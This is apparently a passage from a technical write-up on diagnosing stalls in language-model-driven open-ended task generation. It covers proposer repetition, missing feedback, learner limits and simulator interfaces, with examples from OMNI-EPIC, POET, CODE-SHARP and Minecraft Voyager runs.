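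Gemini often published duplicates when it had no memory of earlier steps. Remembering one step reduced this a lot, but remembering ten led to huge numbers of nearly identical soda cans. Replacing a quarter of Gemini's choices with random ones made the pictures more varied and only slightly less recognisable. Upgrading the model isn't a dependable fix, because the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

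In OMNI-EPIC, nearly all the variation between proposals comes from the archive task that the program picks at random before each one. With 50 tasks in the archive, there are at most 50 different prompts. Rejected proposals don't enter the archive, so if all 50 prompts lead to a rejection, the system will mostly repeat the same rejected ideas. Faldor and colleagues mention a similar risk of cycling and consider it unlikely. A developer could detect cycling by logging how often the same prompt recurs.

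An easy remedy is to add variety to the prompt, for example with a random list of objects or mechanics. CODE-SHARP similarly draws skill categories at random from a fixed set. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), a GPT-based generator of art ideas reused 59.0% of its concepts across runs when it chose from a list, and 74.3% when it could use any concept. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the second counts close matches in meaning.

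Personas are another option. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models answering as a range of ordinary people produced slightly more varied first ideas than real people did. Explicitly creative personas worked less well. One caution is that Earle and colleagues' noisy pictures appeared in the runs with many personas.

A program can measure repetition in the logs by calculating one minus the highest similarity between a new task and any earlier one. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this score for images from simulations. A fixed cut-off can be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of answers that expressed different ideas to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. A developer should therefore set the cut-off using pairs of tasks that people have labelled as the same or different.

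### Separating the other causes

Missing feedback can look like repetition, since in both cases the proposer goes back to tasks it has already covered, as Claude did when its prompt left out the failed tasks. The table's test with another learner's results helps separate the two causes because both copies of the run get prompts of the same length and format. If both copies improve equally, the extra text probably only added variety. If only the copy with the correct results improves, the proposer needed its own learner's results.

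A learner's failure doesn't show that a task is impossible. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses that *Enhanced POET* solved, five each from the beginning, middle and end of its runs, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same amount of computation. The new walkers could solve early courses but did much worse on the middle and late ones. Starting the walkers on flat ground and raising the obstacles in steps of 2% didn't close the gap. A developer should therefore try the stored tasks on learners with different training histories before concluding that the tasks are too hard.

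The program that guides the learner can also be at fault. When Bornemann and colleagues rewrote the CODE-SHARP skills as fixed lists of steps and tested them with the same trained network, the score fell from 50.5 to 14.1. The fixed lists couldn't adapt to the learner's situation, and the language model also made more mistakes when writing them. The original programs had errors too, such as a skill for killing an orc that sent the learner into the dungeon before it had made a stone sword. On average, the language model successfully revised 20 programs per run, which raised the success rate on those skills from 24.3% to 41.0% without further training.

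If the learner solves most tasks and the proposer's descriptions still sound new, the simulator or its interface is the most likely reason the run stopped producing new tasks. In OMNI-EPIC, for instance, a task with water and a task with lava can produce almost the same program. If a person can easily write new tasks with the existing functions, the proposer is the more likely problem. Otherwise, adding one mechanic, such as the ability to grasp objects, should make the number of new tasks rise again. DiCode's goals-only version lost most of the gain, which shows that an interface can also be too narrow from the start.

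The Minecraft runs by Yuan and colleagues show how these tests can narrow down a cause. Most of the agents using their version of Voyager never got past iron tools. A wrong success check can't explain this, because the game's inventory shows which tools an agent has. Neither the game nor the language model's ability explains it, since about half the agents in the control condition made diamond tools with the same model. The code for writing and checking programs also worked well enough when Echo proposed the tasks. The likely cause is therefore Voyager's choice of tasks or the information it used to choose them. Adding only the place and cause of each death to Voyager's prompt would test whether missing feedback was the cause.
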